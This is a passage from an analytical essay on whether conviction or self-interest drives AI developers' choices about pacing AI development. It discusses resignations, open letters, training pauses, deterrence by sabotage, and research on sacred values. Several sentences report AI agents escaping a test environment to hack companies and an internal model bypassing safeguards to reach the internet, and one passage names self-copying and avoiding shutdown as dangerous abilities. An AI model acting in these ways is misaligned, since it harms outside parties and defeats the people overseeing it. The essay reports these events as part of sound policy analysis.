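The simplest explanation for both decisions is that Anthropic values its principles more than a government contract but less than its place in the race. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic, like Sen's committed person, treats some acts as wrong to take part in, but judges the speed of development by its consequences. In that case, it might refuse to build a surveillance system for any amount of money and still never accept a binding promise to pause.

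Anthropic may also have lost money by acting on a civilizational conviction. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep its best models away from competitors who might copy them.

### People who left

An employee who resigns over safety gives up a salary and sometimes much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, so he kept them, but he had refused to sign before he knew that.

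In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit rather than contribute to what he called a race to "self-improving superintelligence". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but he may have kept any shares he had already earned, and researchers with his experience rarely have trouble finding well-paid work.

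Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He has stayed at the company because he believes it is trying its best.

We can't judge Hubinger's sincerity from his decision to stay, since his job and his hope of making AI safer both gave him reason to. Coxon's decision to leave is informative because only one of those two gave a reason to stay. Their stated beliefs about the risk would not have let us predict which of them would leave.

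Many more people at AI companies express alarm than resign. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Most of these employees have evidently not resigned. Some may expect to do more good from inside, and a worried researcher who leaves will probably be replaced by a less worried one.

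### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

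The letter asked only for the ability to slow down if this became necessary. Signing it also took little courage at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which the company itself endorsed the idea and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments and companies would agree on standards and speed limits, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.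 Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The calls are weak evidence of conviction because a rule that binds everyone appeals to profit-seekers caught in a prisoner's dilemma as well as to people who fear a catastrophe.

The companies had other selfish reasons to join in. Berkowitz points out that the US midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators had found AI safety popular, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The industry might escape harsher limits by proposing its own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may like a rule that keeps it ahead. The others may have agreed because they hoped to catch up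 while the leader waited.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape their own regulation to keep competitors out. He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks was right to ask for a greater sacrifice than writing an essay, but failing his test is far from proof of bad faith. A developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe may refuse to slow down alone because it fears giving the lead to someone more reckless. With the invented numbers above, failing the test lowers the chance that an executive is sincere from 50 percent to 39 percent.

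Amodei then proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training. In November, Sacks replied with the more specific argument that these requirements impose fixed costs, which large labs can absorb and small developers cannot. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would equal 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 200 percent for a startup that earns $10 million.

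The details of the proposal count against the charge of regulatory capture. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it covers only companies at or near the frontier, so the startup in the example would be exempt, though the proposal might discourage a company about to reach the frontier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. Still, Amodei gives up very little until the proposal becomes law, and VandeHei and Allen observe that there was no new law eleven weeks after the September essay.

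Lobbying is more reliable evidence of what a company wants than an essay, because a company that privately opposes a rule has to spend money to stop it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against the positions they take in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI could reply that it prefers a single national rule. But if Bores is right about the lobbying, it is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than Altman's tweet.

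### Did anyone slow down alone?

OpenAI kept to its convictions after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It revealed the breach in July 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported Altman's statement that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet.

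A company whose software has just broken into other people's computers has good reason to stop and look for the fault, whatever it believes about humanity's future. The pauses also did not keep OpenAI out of the competition for long, since it released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, at the beginning of September.

Anthropic's delay is the more interesting case because no accident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It would also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. According to Parekh, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against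 misuse improved. Amodei called these further steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the wait is a problem for the incentive view. Gan had expected the companies to keep racing after the White House accord, which left their incentives unchanged, but one of them volunteered to wait.

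The seriousness of the problem depends on how much the delay slows AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research will continue. He considers this a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

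In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is now offering to slow down to 85. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

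The delay may not have cost Anthropic's owners anything either, since the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and Amodei could not have counted on it, but the delay is still hard to describe as a sacrifice of shareholders' money. Transferring staff and pausing releases probably cost more, but those are also the steps that Anthropic could most easily reverse.

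Amodei has been fairly open about how far he is willing to slow down. He wrote in September that democracies can pace themselves only as far as their lead over China allows, a lead he puts at six to twelve months at most. In November, he repeated that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A civilizational conviction, rather than profit, may therefore limit his safety-driven one. But a company that wanted only to stay ahead would set the same limit, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart.

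Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The record of 2026 fits his view well.

### Hunger strikes and violence

Some people outside the companies have risked more. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind promise to stop if its main competitors did. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that he would favour something similar, though there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

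As far as is known, the hunger strikers all ended their strikes before suffering lasting harm. They come closer than any executive to Lloyd's idea of a transcendent interest, because they risked their health, and possibly their lives, for a cause. They had no profits at stake, so we cannot infer from their example what people with shares in an AI company would do.

The firebomb thrown at Altman's home is weaker evidence of conviction than the hunger strikes, given what the suspect's family says about his mental health. The handful of hunger strikers and one alleged attacker are a tiny part of a movement that mostly writes, lobbies and signs letters. It would be unfair to judge the movement by the attack, and most of its members are unlikely to go on hunger strike.

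### Who should be in charge?

In late November 2026, a dispute broke out over whether people should ever hand authority to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic had come to agree that humanity would hand over authority safely and would not fight to keep control. Amodei disputed the report, which Axios stood by, and rejected the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI. Days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

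The disagreement over whether to hand control to AI matters a great deal because it concerns what the race is for, but nobody has had to give up much for their position yet. An employee who welcomes a handover and one who dreads it can work on the same model for the same salary. Opposing a handover would require more sacrifice if AI could make decisions faster than people. A company that insisted on human approval would then fall behind one that did not, unless both had to follow the same limits. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits that all the labs would share.

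### Ideals that survive the competition

The table compares the main cases by what conviction and material interest recommended.

| Case | Conviction | Material interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Keep Altman out | Bring him back | He returned within days |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | Refuse the terms | Accept them | Anthropic refused |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Keep it, or stay ahead of less careful rivals | Drop it | Anthropic dropped it |
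| Coxon's resignation | Leave | Stay | He left |
| Calls for a joint slowdown | Make the call | Make the call | Companies made the call |
| Anthropic's delayed training | Delay | Unclear | A short delay |

Actors' convictions clearly diverged from their interests in only a few of these cases, perhaps partly because the race selects for people whose convictions and interests rarely diverge.

Amodei writes that when he first understood the dangers of AI, he was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all. Others must have asked the same question and decided not to. They do not run AI companies, so their essays get little press coverage. The people who fear AI and end up in charge of it are those who concluded that the best response was to build it carefully.

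The same thing can happen inside a company without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose half of a lab's 100 researchers think it should slow down even if its competitors don't, and the other half disagree. Each year, 20 percent of the remaining researchers who favor slowing down leave, and the lab replaces them with people who oppose it. After five years, only about 16 of the 100 still think the lab should slow down, and opinion within the lab has shifted towards what suits its business.

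The idea that competition selects people for their beliefs differs from Farrell's suspicion that founders fail to understand criticism because their funding depends on not understanding it. Under selection, founders should hold their beliefs before the money arrives, whereas if money changes beliefs, the change should come afterwards. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect, which fits selection. Anthropic changed its mind about its pause commitment after it had grown large. Money may have influenced that change, or the company may simply have learned how its rivals behave.

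People with certain convictions are also more likely to end up leading AI companies. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company pulls its rivals up to its own standards, works better when that company leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Someone who holds this theory can pursue both commercial success and safety by launching a product. Someone who thinks that every new frontier model makes things worse would face a conflict between those goals, and is unlikely to remain in charge of a company that sells such models.

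If this is right, the sincerity of AI leaders is weaker evidence for the conviction view than it seems. Each of them may sincerely act on an ideal, but if one of them had held a less convenient ideal, someone else might now have the job. How far competition works this way depends on how many people could have taken their places. There were few such people in 2015, when OpenAI's founders had to persuade researchers to leave Google for an unproven nonprofit. There are many more now that OpenAI's rivals can raise tens of billions of dollars in a day.

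## Do threats, bargains or arguments move committed actors?

Leaders whose convictions favor racing have little reason to stop on their own. Anyone who wants them to slow down has to threaten them, offer them something or change their minds. What works on a leader who wants to survive may fail with one who would rather die than lose.

### Threats of sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states stop one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

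Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A state that feared for its survival would threaten to disable the rival's project before it was finished. The rival would then hold back because it would expect its bid to fail and perhaps start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an attraction in this because it would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

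According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and go as far as destroying data centres or the chip supply. A state might also attack because it expected its rival to lose control of the AI.

The proposal assumes that leaders value survival above victory at the point where the rival decides not to make its bid. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a state that tries to build superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of finishing, a 60 percent chance of losing the project to sabotage and a 20 percent chance of ending up in a war. Let the present balance of power count as 0, a wrecked project as −1 and a war as −50. If victory is worth w, the bid is worth

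0.2w − 0.6 − 10,

so the state holds back as long as w is below 53. A leader who values victory at 20 will not try. A leader who values it at 1,000 will, and as with fines, no threat of this kind can stop someone who gives victory absolute priority.

The threat also has to be believable. Suppose that if the other state does nothing, the bid succeeds and the defeat costs that state d. If it attacks, it faces a 20 percent chance of defeat and a 20 percent risk of war, for an expected payoff of −0.2d − 10. It will attack only if d is above 12.5. Deterrence therefore works only if states fear defeat enough to risk war over it but do not want victory much more than they fear war. A civilizational conviction can increase both the fear of defeat and the desire for victory, which makes a state's threats more credible and the state harder to deter.

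Governments are probably easier to deter than zealots. A president who wants to win usually also wants a country left to govern, and has to act through generals and officials who may not share the cause. During the Cold War, leaders with strong, opposing ideologies avoided nuclear war for four decades.

But the nuclear comparison may not hold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works out how valuable victory would have to be before a nuclear first strike was worth attempting:

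V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of trying. With I = 1 and D = 100, victory has to be worth 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, 910 if the chance is 10 percent, and 10,000 if it is 1 percent. A state that can reliably strike back is therefore safe from almost anyone who fears retaliation, and both sides survive by waiting. Waiting is not safe in the paper's model of the AI race, because the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, and the loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

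Under MAIM, states would try to get round this by attacking earlier, while the project is still vulnerable, which makes timing critical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan also assumes there is some level of progress that states can detect and stop early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends openness about data centres, clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses, and building data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce misunderstandings and deaths, but they would not change how much a leader values victory.

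Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that deterrence would become more dangerous over time. As AI improves surveillance and defences, covert sabotage may stop working, and states would then have only missiles to threaten each other with.

A state might also attack too soon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive advantage in AI to end another country's existence. Governments may come to fear trampling even if nobody knows whether AI can provide such an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the states that fell behind regularly started military conflicts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

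Sabotage has plenty of precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states will attack a programme they fear, but they are much weaker evidence that the threat of attack deters anyone. All three governments had gone ahead despite having powerful enemies, and North Korea still built the bomb.

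Islamist and nationalist rebels fought the same government in Russia's North Caucasus, and *Islamists and Nationalists* reports that Islamist violence was less sensitive to government coercion. Selective force suppressed nationalist attacks better than indiscriminate force did, but this was not true of Islamist attacks. The article attributes the difference to the rebels' sources of support rather than to their faith. The Islamists relied less on local people, so they could keep fighting even when the government made it dangerous for those people to help them. An AI developer with money and computers in several countries might be hard to coerce for the same reason, whatever it believed.

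### Offers that make people angrier

If threats are too dangerous, someone could offer compensation for restraint. This works well in most disputes, but psychologists have found that it can backfire when the offer involves a *sacred value*, one that people refuse to trade for money or other material goods.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers called people absolutists if they rejected a compromise however much their own side would gain. The absolutists included 46 percent of the settlers on giving up land, 54 percent of the students on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return,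 and around 80 percent of the refugees on the right of return.

Each person then read a hypothetical peace deal. One third of them read only the compromise, one third read it with a material benefit added, and one third read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table gives one set of offers for each group.

| Group | Compromise | Money added | Symbolic concession added |
|---|---|---|---|
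| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

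As an economist would expect, people who were not absolutists objected less when the deal included money. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The offer also backfired in versions that promised a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or attack, instead of money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by nearly half. If half the students would otherwise have felt that way, about a third would have after the concession. Among the refugees, the concessions cut the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by a similar amount. They did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so participants do not seem to have treated them as practical gains.

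Ginges and colleagues conclude that people with sacred values may not weigh costs and benefits at all. A modeller could reply that giving up Jerusalem for money is a worse outcome than giving it up without payment. This makes the payoff model fit the results, but only by adding a shame that the modeller learned about from the experiment. The results also fit Abizadeh's reading of Hobbes, because offering people money insults them by implying that they can be bought, while an apology withdraws an insult.

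The study also quotes two interviews from 2006 in which each speaker wanted the other side to make a verbal concession first. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, wanted Israel to apologize for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, "and then we can talk". Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state.

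These experiments measured what people said about hypothetical deals, and people may find an insulting offer easier to refuse when no real money is involved. The finding that symbolic concessions lowered the settlers' support for violence was also of borderline statistical significance.

### Replications and doubts

Some of the same researchers tried this method on a technology, nuclear energy. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. In the first experiment, they asked 1,418 people about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened more sanctions if Iran refused.

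About 14 percent said that Iran should not stop its nuclear energy programme however great the benefits. When the deal included a promise of money or a threat of sanctions, these people approved of it less and expected more public anger about it. The other participants did not react this way. A second experiment asked 579 people about nuclear weapons, and neither money nor threats backfired, although almost as large a share treated the weapons as sacred. Participants associated nuclear energy more strongly than nuclear weapons with respect, religious duty and national worth.

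The findings from Iran matter for AI because they show that a technology can become sacred within a few decades, and that punishment may then work as badly as payment. But the evidence is thin. Only 193 people held nuclear energy sacred and only 75 held weapons sacred. When Dehghani and colleagues compared the two experiments directly, the difference in how people reacted to incentives was not statistically significant. They also point out that Iran expanded its nuclear work as sanctions tightened, but ordinary fear or ambition could explain that too.

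The effect may also be limited to unusually committed people. In the brain-imaging studies discussed in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, researchers chose participants for their extreme views. These participants showed less activity in regions involved in deliberation when they thought about fighting and dying for sacred values.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a more hopeful result from representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both publics preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. They favoured practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but the popular deals also included access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the Jewish people's nation state. These results do not refute the earlier experiments, because an average can hide a furious minority, but they suggest that most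 people will accept a bargain on matters that the absolutists among them refuse to discuss.

*What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on people's willingness to fight, warns that trying to buy off or punish committed fighters could well backfire, but adds that struggles for power and resources may involve a good deal of calculation.

### Do wars over religion end in deals?

If sacred values rule out bargains, religious civil wars should be unusually hard to settle, and on average they are. The political scientist Isak Svensson found in a 2007 study, summarized by E-International Relations, that negotiation was significantly less likely to end a civil war in which a side had made explicit religious demands.

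According to Nilsson and Svensson's *What We Know*, a religious claim was at issue in 3 percent of the world's conflicts between a government and a rebel group in 1975, and in 55 percent in 2015. Conflicts between people of different faiths over other issues became less frequent. Making religion the subject of the war therefore seems to matter more than having a different religion from the enemy, as Lloyd's reading of Hobbes would lead us to expect.

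The later findings fit her reading less well. Svensson (2015), in *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, reports on a project that studied wars in which at least one side had declared Islamist aims. These wars were less likely to end than others and more likely to start again. But religion was rarely the main issue in peace talks, and the project attributed much of the difficulty to outsiders. Governments had listed the rebels as terrorists and treated the wars as counter-terrorism, while the rebels had linked up with networks such as al-Qaeda. Some of the believers' apparent stubbornness may therefore come from how others treat them.

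Governments ended some of these wars by making peace with Islamist movements, as in the Philippines and Tajikistan, and fourteen Islamist armed groups set up political parties as they stopped fighting. Once the two sides agreed on how to handle the religious question, which the project calls "desacralization", they could deal with the other issues. The weaver and his king would probably also have to settle what to do about the church service before they discussed taxes.

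It is often unclear which wars are religious. The political scientist Monica Toft counted 41 civil wars since 1945 in which religion was central. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) point out in *Getting Religion Wrong* that her notes describe the religious character of 19 of them as ambiguous or disputed. In Iraq in 2003, for example, the first insurgents were mainly members of the fallen ruling party, and jihadists took over the rebellion later. Bormann and colleagues also find that religious differences are no more likely than linguistic ones to lead to civil war. Their criticism concerns how wars begin, so religious claims could still make wars harder to end.

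Toft's *Getting Religion?* proposed that embattled politicians make religious appeals when they calculate that looking pious will help them survive. This theory, which she called "religious outbidding", is a payoff-based explanation of how a war becomes religious. Bormann and colleagues tested it with data on individual organizations and found no sign that outbidding was a common cause of conflict in Muslim-majority or Arab countries.

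### What a bargain could offer AI developers

Most AI developers are unlikely to react like the absolutists in these experiments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it would have meant giving up too much, and OpenAI's employees had shares to protect as well as a mission. People who already weigh their ideals against other interests will probably consider a good offer. The exceptions may be a minority about as large as Iran's, but a minority can matter a great deal if it includes a head of state or researchers a company cannot replace.

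Settlers and refugees also had different things to lose than AI developers do. They were thinking about land and homes that meant something to them and their ancestors. An AI company has investors, contracts and a board, and its directors may have a legal duty to consider an offer even if one of them finds it disgusting.

Even so, the experiments suggest how to make an offer. Suppose a government offers a lab $5 billion in compensation for postponing a model. A lab that cares only about profit will compare the money with what it expects to lose. Staff who joined to prevent a catastrophe might be insulted at being paid to be careful, and staff who think delay kills people might see the money as a bribe to let patients die. Both groups might react better if the government committed to something they cared about, such as faster approval of medical uses of AI or an equal limit on the military's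 own projects.

A symbolic concession by one state could address another's fear of domination. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think such statements give China and Russia good reason to worry about their security. An American president would lose almost nothing by publicly giving up that aim. But a Chinese official may fear defeat more than humiliation, and would want some way to check that the president meant it.

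This is all inference from other conflicts. No one seems to have run a similar experiment on people who build or regulate AI. Researchers could do so fairly easily by asking a few hundred of them whether they would give up a project "no matter how great the benefits", and then varying the offer.

### Arguing from the hawks' own premises

Hobbes's main remedy was to argue from people's own ideals. *The Manhattan Trap* does this with American hawks, who want the United States to build superintelligence before China.

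Katzke and Futerman accept two of the hawks' assumptions without defending them. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that put their survival first. They then argue that if the hawks are right about this, racing is self-defeating for three reasons:

- *War.* An AI that could overcome any army could also disable China's nuclear deterrent. China would then have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished.
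- *Loss of control.* An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be an equally great threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It could also give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, before rivals could catch up, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it.
- *Concentrated power.* Whoever controlled such an AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, and could carry out a coup.

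Katzke and Futerman argue that a project of this size would be very hard to hide, so hawks could not count on secrecy to avoid a war. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If spies could steal the work, China would keep up, and if they could not, China would have more reason to bomb the project. China might refrain from attacking if it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

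The argument about power comes closest to what Hobbes did with Scripture. Many hawks want America to win because it is a liberal democracy, and Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's hope of relying on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution. They reply that the Framers feared concentrated power, and that a race would concentrate it quickly, secretly and without consulting the public. A hawk who values the Constitution can accept this argument and remain just as concerned about China.

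Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, their name for what Moehler calls an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspectors would not have to be perfect.

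That low figure depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Under the hawks' assumptions, a state that holds back alone ends up at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves describe as a worst case for a state that puts survival first. The table shows how their illustration changes if defeat counts as −100, and then if a race between both states is almost as bad.

| | Original numbers | Defeat is terrible | Defeat and racing are both terrible |
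|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Race alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −90 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Trust needed to hold back | 11% | 93% | 56% |

A hawk who believes that losing the race would be terrible, but not that racing would be, will hold back only if nearly certain that the rival will too. An argument for restraint therefore has to convince the hawk that racing is about as dangerous as losing. The hawk would then need only slightly better than even odds that the rival will hold back, and inspections might plausibly provide that assurance.

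Leaders who want to survive may still build superintelligence, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement would change their choice only if it reduced the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent.

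Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that countries could verify an agreement on superintelligence. Arms treaties often fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. Ordinary AI would be very hard to control by treaty, because it has many civilian uses and armies use much the same systems as civilians. But a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that other countries could see without sending in inspectors. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed much less computing power. More efficient training methods would therefore weaken the agreement.

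Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that survival comes first, so its argument cannot persuade someone who rejects that premise. The paper mentions the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought during the Manhattan Project that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who believed the opposite, that extinction is better than a rival's rule, could accept the rest of the argument and still race. There may be few such people, but the argument has not visibly persuaded the others either. Seven months after the paper appeared, the US government called winning the race "imperative".

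### Caution for people who love progress

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, addressed accelerationists in a similar way. In his essay *My techno-optimism*, published in 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, because some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them.

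Vitalik Buterin calls his position *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. It favours vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check what they read. Buterin also argues that societies in which defence is easy tend to be freer, because people in them need less protection from a powerful ruler. That gives a libertarian who dislikes regulation a reason to care which technologies come first.

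Up to this point, Buterin asks accelerationists to give up very little, since they can build what he recommends and still build AI as fast as they like. But he also regards AI as different from earlier inventions, because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. In a follow-up in January 2025, he considered giving the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. A reader who started from Andreessen's love of technology would have to change their views a great deal to accept that idea.

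The weakness of d/acc is that it is hard to say what counts as defensive. An AI that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Two people who accept Buterin's principle could therefore disagree about every important model. His essays gave accelerationists who worried about AI a name for their position, but we can't infer from that how many of them changed their minds.

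### What happens when both sides listen

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute study of whether patient argument can bring people closer together on AI. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The worried participants were all experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

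After much discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

This setting was close to ideal for persuasion, because nobody's salary or company depended on the answer and the participants had agreed to consider opposing views seriously. AI executives are unlikely to move more after reading an open letter. But the disagreement seems to be about facts rather than sacred values. Both groups put fairly high odds on AI leading to some extremely bad outcome within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics, and they differed mainly over how fast the world could change.

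Future evidence may narrow the disagreement slightly more than argument does. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would discover dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, but they were forecasting their own reactions, and people may respond more strongly to a real event than to the thought of one.

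### The price of an official doctrine

Hobbes would have expected adults with firm opinions to keep them. For a lasting peace, he relied on teaching the next generation, with a sovereign deciding what teachers could say. For AI, this would require an authority that could rule on how dangerous the technology is and who may safely own it, and could keep people who disagree out of universities, laboratories and perhaps public debate.

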